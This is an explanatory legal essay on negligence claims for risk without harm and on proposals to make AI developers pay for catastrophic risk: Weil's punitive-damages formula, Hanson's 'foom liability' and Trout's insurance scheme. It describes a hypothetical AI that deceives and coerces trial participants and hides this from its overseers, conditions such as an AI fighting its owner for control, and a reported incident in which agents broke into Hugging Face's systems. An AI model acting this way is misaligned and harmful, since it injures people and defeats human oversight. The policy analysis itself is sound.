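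A year later the Lords came closer to treating risk as damage. Several employers had exposed the workers in *Barker v Corus* (2006) to asbestos, and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused their mesothelioma. The Lords made each employer pay a share of the damages that reflected the risk it had imposed, as Rosenberg and McCarthy had proposed. Lord Hoffmann described the creation of that risk as the damage, but a worker could claim only after developing the disease. Parliament quickly reversed the division of liability for mesothelioma, so a victim could again recover full damages from one employer.

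### Whether courts are working round the rule

Adar and Perry describe many of these decisions as circumventing the harm requirement by finding that a risk has caused some other harm or is itself a harm. The description fits Massachusetts, where the bodily change does little except satisfy the requirement, and the French cases about listed sites, where judges presumed the harm. It is less convincing for New Jersey, because a resident who has to pay for examinations has lost money, and a court can compensate her for that without pretending that she is ill.

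The outcomes mostly favour theorists who say that negligence requires an injury. The theories disagree about the pure case, in which a neighbour never learned of the release, needed no tests and never fell ill. She could not recover damages for negligence in any of these courts, even those that were generous to plaintiffs about nearly everything else.

The courts' reasons offer the theorists less support. Except in *Babstock*, judges seldom denied that the defendant had wronged the people it endangered. They worried about the number of claims, the difficulty of pricing a risk and the money left for the sick, or they followed precedent. These reasons can justify the harm requirement even if Adar and Perry are right that carelessness wrongs everyone it endangers. But they depend on facts that can change, such as how well scientists can measure a risk, and they are weaker when a small group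 faces a large, well-understood risk.

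## The proposal to allow negligence claims without harm, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Adar and Perry, law professors at the University of Haifa, went further than the most generous courts and proposed abolishing the harm requirement, so that people could sue over carelessness itself. They agree with Stephen Perry, a different author, that a risk is not a harm, so compensation would still require a loss. A healthy neighbour of the chemical plant could sue, but only for a remedy other than compensation.

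They wrote that nobody had yet argued directly against the idea, so they answered objections taken from earlier work on related questions.

### Whether the rules contradict each other

On the orthodox account of negligence, the plant owes each neighbour a duty of care, and she has a matching right. The plant breaches that duty when it acts carelessly, before its carelessness can make anyone ill. Adar and Perry conclude that the plant has already violated her right at that point, and that calling this a breach of duty while denying her any claim is contradictory. They ask what makes the later injury wrongful if the breach was not. They find the same contradiction in Judge Andrews's view that people owe the duty to society at large, because a breach of a public duty is still a breach.

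They see two solutions. Courts could abolish the duty of care and treat damages as the price of an accident. People would then be free to be careless as long as they paid for the injuries, and judges would lose an important way to limit liability. Or courts could abolish the harm requirement. Negligence would then resemble trespass and breach of contract, for which a person can sue without having lost anything.

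But the injury reading of the duty also removes the contradiction, because the plant has then not yet broken its duty to anyone who is well. Adar and Perry know that many lawyers describe the duty this way, but they reject the description because negligence law has never required people to avoid harm altogether. Under the injury reading, people do not have to do that either, since they must avoid only injuries that result from unreasonable risk.

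They also argue that courts awarding punitive damages for recklessness must be punishing what the defendant did before the injury. But plaintiffs who receive such awards have usually been injured, so a court could equally be punishing the defendant for recklessly injuring them.

"Contradiction" is too strong a word even on the risk reading. A court can recognise that someone has behaved wrongly towards a person and still refuse that person a remedy, as the House of Lords did with a prisoner whose legal letters officers had opened in bad faith. If the plant has violated the neighbour's right, a court needs a reason to refuse her a remedy, but there may be such a reason.

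### Unequal treatment and the worry about freedom

Adar and Perry also give moral reasons for the risk reading. A person who exposes someone else to unreasonable danger takes more freedom than he is entitled to and leaves her with less safety than she is due. He fails to treat her as an equal, even if he never thinks about her. He also threatens important interests, such as her life and health. Even if he never injures her, she may worry about the danger, pay for precautions, find that her house has lost value, or avoid public gatherings during an epidemic because other people won't wear masks.

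They add that a small extra risk may cross an important threshold, as when carelessness raises someone's risk of harm from 49% to 51% and so makes harm more likely than not. This argument is less convincing, because raising the risk from 10% to 12% is just as bad for her.

None of these effects reaches the neighbour who never hears of the release, but Adar and Perry think the unequal treatment is enough to wrong her. They accept that if a tile falls from a carelessly run building site and breaks a man's nose, he has a claim to compensation that the people who walked past safely do not have. They say only that those people have a complaint of their own.

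This is a plausible account of how the release wronged the neighbour. It will not persuade Ripstein, who holds that a person in danger has kept everything that was hers, or Hurd, who denies that risking is a wrong. The argument from equality depends on the premise that the plant can wrong the neighbour by how it treated her, even though it took nothing from her, and that premise is the point in dispute.

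Goldberg and Zipursky had raised a different worry in *Unrealized Torts*, suggesting that the harm requirement gives people some room to act without fear of lawsuits, and that life without it might feel intolerable. Adar and Perry reply that the standard of care already balances one person's freedom against another's safety, so allowing claims without harm would take away no freedom that a careless person ought to have.

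That is a good answer on behalf of the people he endangers, but lawsuits also burden people who were careful. At present a driver seldom has to defend his driving in civil court unless he has had an accident. Without the harm requirement, any pedestrian he passed could make him do so. Many drivers would also lose, because even good drivers often make errors. Adar and Perry limit their moral claim to substantial risks, which would exclude most of these errors, but a driver might have to go to court to show that the risk he created was not substantial.

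### Preventing the harm

Ordinary negligence law already gives the plant a reason to buy the $2 million filter, since it can expect to pay $10 million to the sick if it does not. Adar and Perry point out that this incentive often fails because companies misjudge risks, insurance makes them less careful, and some could not pay the damages. If a court can tell that the filter is worth buying, Adar and Perry see no economic reason to wait until people fall ill.

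One objection is that the plant might pay twice. If every neighbour collected $10,000 for the risk and the ten who fell ill later collected $1 million each, the plant would pay $20 million for $10 million of expected harm. Deducting the earlier $10,000 from each $1 million award would reduce the total only to $19.9 million.

Adar and Perry answer that the excess does no damage if courts apply the standard of care correctly. A plant that buys the $2 million filter is not careless and owes nothing, so a heavier penalty for leaving it out gives the plant no reason to do more. But courts make mistakes. Suppose the only available filter costs $15 million, so the plant may reasonably do without it, but the managers expect a jury to blame them anyway. They would leave the filter out if they faced $10 million in damages, but would buy it if they faced $20 million, spending $5 million more than the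 harm it prevents. Adar and Perry give a similar example and say that nobody knows how common such mistakes are.

They would reduce the problem by relying mainly on injunctions, which make the plant pay only for the precaution, and by allowing each person to sue only once.

### Five remedies

The table sets out the remedies that Adar and Perry consider for someone who has suffered no harm.

| Remedy | When a court might grant it | When many people are in danger |
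|---|---|---|
| Injunction | The danger continues, money would be inadequate, and the order is fair to both sides | One plaintiff's order protects everyone |
| Nominal damages | The defendant imposed an unreasonable risk, whether or not it has passed | The same token sum for everyone, or none |
| Punitive damages | The conduct was outrageous, and not merely careless | One modest award to one plaintiff |
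| Disgorgement | The defendant made a measurable gain, especially by knowingly saving money on safety | A single proceeding for all claims, or another remedy |
| Risk-based damages | Rarely, because courts find risk hard to measure and later liability may deter enough | An injunction or selected punitive awards instead |

An injunction and a token sum fit the idea that the plant has violated a right to reasonable safety, because an injunction enforces the right and a token sum acknowledges it. The other three remedies are harder to connect to the neighbour. Adar and Perry say that the main purpose of risk-based damages is deterrence. Deterrence requires the plant to pay, but it gives no reason for the money to go to her. Weinrib found the same difficulty in economic theories of tort. Disgorgement also has this problem. Dividing the plant's $2 million saving equally would give each neighbour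 $2,000, although a neighbour at twice the risk would have twice the complaint.

Existing law would also limit some of these awards. In Canada, *Babstock* allows disgorgement only for a completed wrong, though Adar and Perry would count the carelessness itself as a completed wrong. Some American states do not allow punitive damages without compensatory damages, and the US Constitution limits the size of punitive awards.

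### Claims by people who will never be ill

If an activity carries a 1% risk, about a hundred people could sue over it for every one it injures. Adar and Perry expect far fewer claims, because patients rarely know that a doctor has ignored a protocol, and most people who learn of a danger will not think a lawsuit worth the trouble. Where many people know of the same danger, a court can hear their claims together. It can also restrict the remedies or demand stronger evidence from anyone who wants money.

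These answers deal with the number of lawsuits but partly weaken the argument about prevention, because people who do not know they are in danger cannot ask a court to remove it. The proposal would therefore most help groups like the plant's neighbours, who share a danger that somebody has discovered.

The rule that each person may sue only once would discourage even them. Before any illness appears, a neighbour's prospect of compensation is worth $10,000, provided she could prove her case and the plant could pay. She would be foolish to give that up for a token dollar. Suing for an injunction could also leave her worse off. Suppose the release is half finished and has so far given each neighbour a 0.5% risk. A neighbour who stops it spares everyone the remaining 0.5%, but gives up a prospect of compensation worth $5,000 for the risk she has already run. The other 999 receive the same protection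 and keep their claims, so every neighbour has a reason to wait for somebody else to sue.

Adar and Perry concede that the rule might seem harsh. They could limit the rule to people who accept money for the risk, because an injunction does not make the plant pay twice.

The new claim would also affect neighbours who do nothing. Courts do not compensate a victim for losses she could reasonably have avoided, and Adar and Perry note that this rule might apply as soon as a healthy person knows she has a claim. If a $500 treatment would remove a neighbour's risk, she could recover the $500, but if she refused the treatment and fell ill, she might not recover the $1 million.

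### Why courts rarely forbid carelessness in advance

Judges first used injunctions mainly to protect property, then extended them to reputation, privacy and business interests. Adar and Perry find it strange that judges rarely use them to protect people's lives and health from negligence. In their view, the railroad worker Michael Buckley could not have obtained an order to stop his exposure to asbestos.

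Adar and Perry argue that the harm requirement makes it difficult to get an injunction against careless conduct. An ordinary injunction stops a wrong, and carelessness is not the tort of negligence until it injures someone. A precautionary injunction requires a high probability of harm, which careless conduct seldom creates for any one person. They think the obstacle remains even after an injury. If a plant releases a substance that makes a woman ill and then keeps releasing it, the continuing danger to her is again only a risk.

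The gap is narrower for people who own land. They can sometimes seek an injunction by suing in nuisance, the tort of unreasonably interfering with the use and enjoyment of land. Workers and patients usually have no such alternative.

Adar and Perry would have courts presume in favour of an order when someone's safety is at stake and the defendant could take a simple and effective precaution. The plaintiff would have to show that the risk was unreasonable, but not that she was likely to be harmed. This would greatly help the plant's neighbours. Failing to install the filter is careless because of the danger to all of them together, so one neighbour could obtain an order to install it on everyone's behalf.

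A person can support this change without accepting the risk reading. Even if each neighbour has only a right not to be injured, the release will almost certainly violate somebody's right. A court could protect that right by accepting a lower probability that the particular plaintiff will be harmed.

### A flood that might reach Huaraz

A German court had to decide how likely a harm must be before the person in danger has a claim. Saúl Luciano Lliuya owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a glacial lake. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE, arguing that emissions from its power plants had helped melt the glaciers and so increased the risk of a flood. He asked RWE to pay a share of the cost of protective measures equal to its share of global emissions. By the time of the judgment that share was 0.38%, which came to a payment of roughly €17,000, according to Columbia Law School's *What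 Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*.

Lliuya relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which is reproduced in Klein's *Saúl Luciano Lliuyas Klage gegen RWE* (2025). The section lets an owner require anyone who interferes with his property to remove the interference, and sue for an injunction if he has reason to fear more of it. The law firm CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* explains that the person responsible must bear the cost regardless of fault. The claim was therefore not in negligence, and Lliuya did not have to show that RWE had been careless.

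A court in Essen dismissed the case in 2016. According to the law firm Noerr's *Lliuya v RWE landmark ruling against major greenhouse gas emitters*, the judges thought RWE could not be responsible for interference in Peru when so many others had contributed to the emissions. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm disagreed and examined the danger to the house. On 28 May 2025 it held that major emitters can in principle be liable under German private law, but it rejected Lliuya's claim because he had not proved that interference with his property was imminent.

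The two court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood wave reaching the house within thirty years at 1%, according to Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025), or at less than 1%, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). They expected the water to be at most 20 centimetres deep, too shallow to affect the structure. Lliuya's own expert objected that they had not sufficiently considered climate change. He said that thawing permafrost was weakening the rock and raised the chance to 10% or even 20%, but the court followed its own experts.

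Lliuya's chance of a flood was about the same as the chance of disease for each of the plant's neighbours, but the threatened harm was much smaller. The decision therefore does not settle how a German court would treat a 1% chance of serious illness.

Lliuya's case against RWE shows what can happen when a court considers only the danger to one claimant. The money was to go towards flood defences for the whole community, according to a report on SpaceDaily, but the court asked what a flood would do to Lliuya's house. If it had decided whether the risk was unreasonable, as Adar and Perry recommend, it could have compared the cost of precautions with the danger to everyone below the lake. But their proposal would have required Lliuya to prove that RWE ran its power plants carelessly, which German law did not require.

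### Avoiding harm before repairing it

Keating (2025), in *Reasonableness and Risk*, replies to critics of his 2022 book of the same name, which argues that respect for people's rights comes before reparation. He calls repair "tort law's second-best solution", a phrase that Papayannis (2025) quotes in *Tort Law without Interpersonal Justice*, in the same issue of the *Journal of European Tort Law*. Keating observes that payment can seldom fully undo a physical injury. A company can rebuild a dock that its ship has damaged, but it cannot bring back someone killed by its blasting.

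This seems to favour the healthy neighbours, but Keating also holds that risk matters in tort law mainly because harm does. His view gives a court a reason to stop the release while that can still prevent illness, but not to pay a neighbour who was never harmed. Papayannis likewise allows that imposing an unreasonable risk on someone may wrong her, but denies that it is the sort of wrong she can sue for.

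Keating and Papayannis disagree about activities that cause harm even when people take every reasonable precaution. In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement* (1970), a New York cement plant had installed the best equipment available, but its dust still fell on its neighbours' land. Keating thinks the plant did wrong only if it caused the damage and failed to pay for it. Papayannis objects that this is hard to reconcile with putting rights before repair. He thinks the plant had a duty not to harm its neighbours, even if it could not fulfil that duty. He accepts, though, that such duties do not normally justify closing a lawful business. Keating replies that the court knew exactly how to stop the harm. Existing New York law called for an injunction, which would have shut the plant, and the court changed the law to allow damages instead.

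If judges hesitated to close a plant whose dust was already falling on the neighbours' land, they will be more reluctant to close one over a 1% risk. Adar and Perry can reply that they want orders only against unreasonable risks, and that an order to install a $2 million filter would not close the plant. If closure were the only way to prevent the release, running the plant would be careless under the economic test they use only if closing it cost less than the $10 million of expected illness, and a judge would have to make that comparison before anyone was ill.

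## Proposals to charge AI developers before a catastrophe, 2023 to 2026

The chemical plant's neighbours can expect compensation if they fall ill, as long as the company can still pay. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues that victims of artificial intelligence (AI) can't count on compensation, because most of the expected harm from advanced systems would come from disasters too large for any company to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes charging developers for the risk of those disasters in advance, through lawsuits over smaller accidents.

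### Losses that nobody could pay

A judgment-proof company has less reason to be careful, because it can lose only what it has. Insurance raises that limit, but not enough to cover a catastrophe. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil put the largest liability policies at about $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so a $10 billion policy would cover about a thousand deaths. If an AI system helped terrorists build a biological weapon that killed a million people, the victims' families would bear most of the loss.

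If an AI system caused human extinction, there would be no court and no claimant. Weil imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a system that has a one in a million chance of destroying the world. At $10 million each, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, so the expected loss of life is $80 billion. The company's expected gain is only $50 billion, so the gamble is bad for the world. But a company worth $1 trillion could lose no more than that, which makes its own expected loss only $1 million. American law widens the gap, because in almost every state nobody can recover for the value that a dead person's life had to that person. Weil says that the law, taken literally, would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero.

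Cristian Trout, who now works for an AI insurance company, thinks inability to pay for insurable losses is less of a problem among the biggest developers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimates that commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion, and he finds little evidence that the major developers would be unable to pay losses of that size. He expects competition for market share and founders' overconfidence to distort their decisions more. His argument does not resolve the problem of paying for losses of $1 trillion.

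A proposal on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's blog (2025) would make the other AI firms jointly cover any damages that one firm could not pay. Each would contribute according to its risk, which a formula might estimate from its computing power and AI revenue. Firms would then have a reason to monitor one another. But the industry's combined wealth is also limited, and firms would still pay only after a disaster.

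### Weil's proposal

Weil first proposes strict liability. Under negligence, someone injured by an AI system has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented her injury. Often she could not, because nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Nor could she argue that the developer should have kept the system off the market, because courts ask how carefully someone carried out an activity, such as whether a driver was speeding, and not whether the activity was worth the danger. Weil would have courts treat the training and release of some AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category for uncommon activities that remain very risky even when people take care. *Your AI Breaks It?*, his essay for the magazine Noema, gives the example of a pet tiger, whose owner has to pay if it bites off a neighbour's hand, however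 careful he was.

His second step is compulsory insurance, with more cover required for systems with more dangerous capabilities. Under the proposal in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024), a developer could release a system only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it a policy it could afford, or investors to put up the money instead. The threat of liability may not worry executives who do not believe in catastrophic risk, but an insurer with its own money at stake has to take that risk seriously. Only a legislature could impose the insurance requirement.

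Insurance cannot cover the largest losses, so the third step is punitive damages. When a system causes a modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the risk of catastrophe as well as the harm. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

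Only people who had been injured could sue under Weil's scheme. The risk to everyone else would affect only how much the developer pays, and the plaintiffs would collect money for a danger that the whole world shared. Because Weil aims to deter developers rather than compensate victims, he suggests diverting some of that money to an AI safety fund.

### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the punitive damages among the people a system injures:

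S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, judged by what a reasonable developer should have known when it trained or released the system. C_P is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and C_T is the total compensable harm the system could be expected to cause.

E_P is an elasticity, which measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if halving those injuries would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if halving them would cut that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average elasticity for all compensable harms. Under the ratio, plaintiffs receive more money if their injuries came from the same fault that might have caused the catastrophe.

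Suppose, for example, that N is $2 billion and that the system deceives a hundred trial participants and overcharges a hundred patients through arithmetic errors. Each person loses $100,000, so C_T is $20 million. Halving the deception would halve the catastrophic risk, so its elasticity is 1. Halving the billing errors would reduce the catastrophic risk by an eighth, so their elasticity is 0.25. The average elasticity is 0.625.

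| | Deceived participant | Overcharged patient |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages (C_P) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Share of compensable harm (C_P / C_T) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Relative elasticity (E_P / E_A) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Punitive award (S) | $16 million | $4 million |
| Total for the group | $1.6 billion | $400 million |

The awards add up to $2 billion, the full expected cost of the catastrophe. The hard part is finding N. Weil suggests that researchers could test how likely a system is to be able to cause a catastrophe by each route, and how likely it would be to do so if it could. Adding up the expected harm from the routes they think of would give a minimum figure.

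### When the small accident is unlikely

C_T is an *expected* harm, so it depends on how likely the small accident was. Suppose that, at release, the system had only a 10% chance of deceiving anyone in the clinical trial and could cause no other compensable harm. C_T is then $1 million instead of $10 million, and if the deception occurs, the formula awards each participant $200 million. The developer has to pay $20 billion in one case out of ten for its expected payment to equal $2 billion. If the chance was 1%, it would have to pay $200 billion, and the judgment-proof problem returns.

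Weil suggests that estimating C_T mostly means working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. This keeps the award at $2 billion, but a developer with a 10% chance of being sued expects to pay only $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created. Developers therefore pay in full under the formula only if small accidents are likely enough for the resulting awards to be collectable.

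Weil accepts a version of this point. His proposal works only if developers expect that a dangerous system will probably cause one of these small accidents, which he calls warning shots, before it causes a catastrophe. It does not require many of them. He concedes that liability will not deter developers enough if the worst dangers come without warning.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents that serve as warning shots without reducing the risk of catastrophe. The formula partly guards against this. If a developer halves the injuries in the clinical trial without making a catastrophe less likely, C_T also halves, each remaining participant's punitive award doubles, and the total stays at $2 billion. But a developer that prevents every small accident pays nothing, however dangerous its system remains.

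In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his paper, Weil replies that this is why the elasticity should be weighted so heavily. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large risk. His formula does not quite do this, because it compares each elasticity with the average. If precautions against every kind of small harm would barely reduce the catastrophic risk, all the elasticities are equally low and the ratio of each to the average is 1. The developer then faces the full $2 billion for accidents it can prevent without much reducing the risk of a catastrophe. An absolute measure would avoid this, but it would also leave much of the risk uncharged.

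### Hanson's "foom liability"

The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar proposal in 2023 in *Foom Liability*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly, acquires different values and escapes its owners' control. Hanson considers this unlikely, but he looked for a policy that would do a lot of good if the danger is real and little harm if it is not. He expected many near misses for every such disaster, and argued that penalising near misses would therefore also discourage disasters. Like Weil, he wanted strict liability and compulsory insurance.

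His formula for damages is D = (M + H) × F^k. H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose. The exponent k (Hanson's own letter is N) counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It was acting as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
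- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole other people's property.

With invented values of $1 million for M and 2 for F, the developer would owe $88 million if the clinical trial did $10 million of harm and met three conditions, or about $2.8 billion if it met all eight.

Hanson's formula is easier to apply because nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but for the same reason the damages may be far above or below the expected loss. Weil told Filan that the formula seemed arbitrary, since it gives every condition equal weight and treats some matters of degree as yes-or-no questions. He also doubted that it would restrain juries much, because they would still have to decide questions such as whether a system was "sorta kinda self-improving". If someone devised a better formula with quantities that juries could estimate, he would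 be happy for a legislature to require it.

Both men rely on insurance for the middle range of losses. A LessWrong response to Hanson, also called *Foom Liability*, would require the most ambitious developers to insure against something like $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. The upper figure is five times Trout's estimate of what the commercial market can supply. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose filling the gap with catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose the money they put up if a specified disaster occurs.

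### Trout's objections and his alternative

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four objections to Weil's punitive damages. First, the damages would be unprecedented, might violate constitutional due process, and would require a change affecting all of tort law. Second, small harms correlated with catastrophes might be hard to find. Third, courts would estimate the correlations inconsistently and without using all the available information. Fourth, the threat of such damages would be such an indirect and noisy signal to developers that they might prefer to spend the money on lawyers.

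Weil concedes much of the first objection. He knows of no precedent for basing punitive damages on a risk that never led to harm, and he sees no way for courts to change the rules for AI alone. He therefore expects the change to come from legislatures, if it comes at all. He responds to doubts about the quality of the estimates by pointing out that regulators also have to judge how large the risks are, and must do so before a system has failed in a revealing way.

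He also argues that large jury errors do not spoil the incentive, provided the errors do not lean in one direction. This is true only while developers can pay what juries award. Suppose the right award is $10 billion, and half of juries award $1 billion while the other half award $19 billion. The awards are correct on average, but a developer that can pay at most $10 billion expects to pay only $5.5 billion, because the judgment-proof problem caps the high awards without raising the low ones.

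Trout would instead have the government insure developers and charge them for the risk in advance. Anyone training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be. To estimate their probability, it would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answers and predict everyone else's, and the agency pays more for answers that are more common than predicted. In theory, respondents who expect most of the others to be honest do best by answering honestly too. Developers have a reason to play down the risk, so the agency could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. The fees would help fund safety research.

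Under Trout's scheme, the developer with a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe would pay about $2 billion before training the system. The fee would be due whether or not a warning shot occurred, which solves the biggest problem with Weil's scheme. Trout acknowledges that a government could not pay anyone after human extinction, so the "insurance" against that risk is really a tax. Like a driver's contribution to Schroeder's fund, the fee would be risk-based liability that gave nothing to people who were merely endangered.

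Trout's scheme depends on how precisely the survey can distinguish one developer from another. Trout criticises the US government's fees for nuclear plants because they were based on each plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run it more safely. A fee based mainly on computing power would have the same fault. Weil makes the same objection to a general tax on AI, since two systems of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

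In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes making AI developers strictly liable, up to a cap, for catastrophes that insurers can cover, and requiring them to carry insurance. The rules would also apply to events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. He thinks a cap far above $200 billion would discourage development without making developers more careful. He takes the cap from American nuclear law. Weil considers that law a poor model because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe and regulators can require it, but nobody can yet write such rules for advanced AI. Weil therefore wants developers to bear the cost of the worst outcomes.

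### American limits on punitive damages

American courts usually award punitive damages only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness. That requirement makes sense if punitive damages express society's condemnation, but not if they correct for defendants paying too little. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that if only one victim in four successfully sues, the one who does should recover four times her loss. Courts have not adopted this as a general rule. Weil's proposal goes further because it would charge developers for harm that has not happened, whereas the other three victims in Polinsky and Shavell's example were injured.

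The Constitution also limits the amount of punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a buyer discovered that BMW had repainted his new car without telling him. His loss was $4,000, and the Alabama courts awarded him $2 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court held that the award violated due process. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties the law set for similar misconduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected punitive damages of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional.

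Weil's trial participants would each receive two hundred times their compensation. If the multiple were nine instead, they would each receive $900,000, or $90 million in total, which is 4.5% of the expected cost of the catastrophe.

The words "potential harm" seem to allow punitive damages far larger than the actual loss. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the plaintiff had lost only $19,000, but the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. The lead opinion borrowed an example from a West Virginia case, in which a man fires wildly into a crowd but breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, and a jury could reasonably make him pay thousands. This is close to Weil's idea of a near miss.

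But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court said that the potential harm must be harm to the *plaintiff*, and that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for injuring people who are not in court. Suppose the catastrophe in the clinical trial example would have killed everyone. At $10 million a life, a 0.2% chance of death is an expected loss of $20,000 for each participant. Adding that to the plaintiff's $100,000 barely changes the permitted award. A $20 million award would look modest if a court instead counted the full $10 million, as the *TXO* judges counted the full loss that the scheme threatened. But a court seems unlikely to do that for a danger that had a one in 500 chance of occurring, especially if the developer was not reckless.

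Weil thinks a statute might make large awards easier to defend, because it would warn developers of what they could owe. Fair notice was one of the Supreme Court's concerns in *Gore*. A statute would not remove the objection in *Williams* to punishing a defendant for harm to strangers. A legislature could avoid that objection by charging a fee for the risk, as Trout proposes, instead of calling the payment a punishment.

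### Legislation

Recent laws and bills on AI in Europe and the United States have mostly left the harm requirement in place. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. But claimants can recover only for death, personal injury, property damage, or the loss or corruption of data. Psychological harm counts as personal injury only if it is medically recognised, so ordinary worry about a dangerous system would not be enough.

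In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to prove fault and causation in national courts. The directive would have helped only people who had suffered damage. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to adopt safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general enforces it, and the Act gives private citizens no right to sue.

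California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI systems. Its original version would also have given certified developers some protection against injury claims. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to private verification more generally. He argues that letting developers choose their own auditors creates a conflict of interest, whereas an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own capital.

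Two federal bills introduced in 2025 would change AI developers' liability, but neither would create a private claim for risk alone. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers for harm caused by defective AI systems, while the RISE Act would protect developers from some claims when professionals use their products.

The American Law Institute is also preparing principles on civil liability for AI, which courts will be free to follow or ignore. Mark Geistfeld, who leads the drafting, is wary of Weil's first step. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), he argues that strict liability for businesses could hurt the people it is supposed to protect, because it would raise the cost of insuring against injury.

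Weil admits that American legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. He hopes AI will be an exception, because lawmakers alarmed enough to consider banning or pausing the most powerful systems might find it less drastic to make developers pay for the risks they create.

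## What each theory implies for claims against AI developers

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that an AI developer already owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger. Some AI systems might endanger everybody, far more people than the thousand neighbours endangered by the chemical plant. An invented case and a real one show how the theories of tort would deal with such a developer.

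In the invented case, a developer skips a round of safety tests that would have cost it $2 billion, mostly through delay. Without the tests, running its new system carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic that would kill 80 million people, or 1% of the world's population. The tests would have removed the danger. The pandemic does not happen, and the developer withdraws the system. At $10 million a life, the deaths would have been a loss of $800 trillion, so the expected loss was $800 billion. Each person faced a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, an expected loss of $100.

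The real case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing two of its models when about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face's systems. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* attributes that number to reports by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. A later lawsuit alleges that the agents took credentials and reached parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service. The company had to contain the breach and, according to Jacobs's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, examine more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI's agents also tried to get into US government websites that year.

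The theorists discussed so far worked mainly from cases about drivers, doctors and factories. The applications to AI below are inferences from their theories.

### If the pandemic never happens

Most of the theories give nobody a claim over the pandemic that did not happen. Coleman's duty of repair and Stephen Perry's account of how to allocate losses both require a loss, and nobody has suffered one. The developer has not used or damaged anyone's body or property, so Ripstein would say that it wronged nobody, and Weinrib would say that the wrong has no sufferer. Goldberg and Zipursky would say that no tort is complete. Under Coleman's early annulment thesis, the developer has a wrongful gain of $2 billion, which a fine could cancel, but no individual has a claim to the money.

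They would have said the same about the plant's healthy neighbours, but the risk of a catastrophe is harder to measure. Scientists could estimate the plant's risk from how often similar exposures led to disease, but there is no comparable record of AI systems causing worldwide catastrophes. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that Anthropic's chief executive suggested a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes from AI, and that an Anthropic employee put the chance that it could kill everyone at 10%. These figures are judgments about the whole technology, not frequencies. The developer's 1 in 1,000 would likewise describe only what the evidence supported, and Stephen Perry's argument that such a risk is not a harm is strongest here. The figure could still show that the developer was careless.

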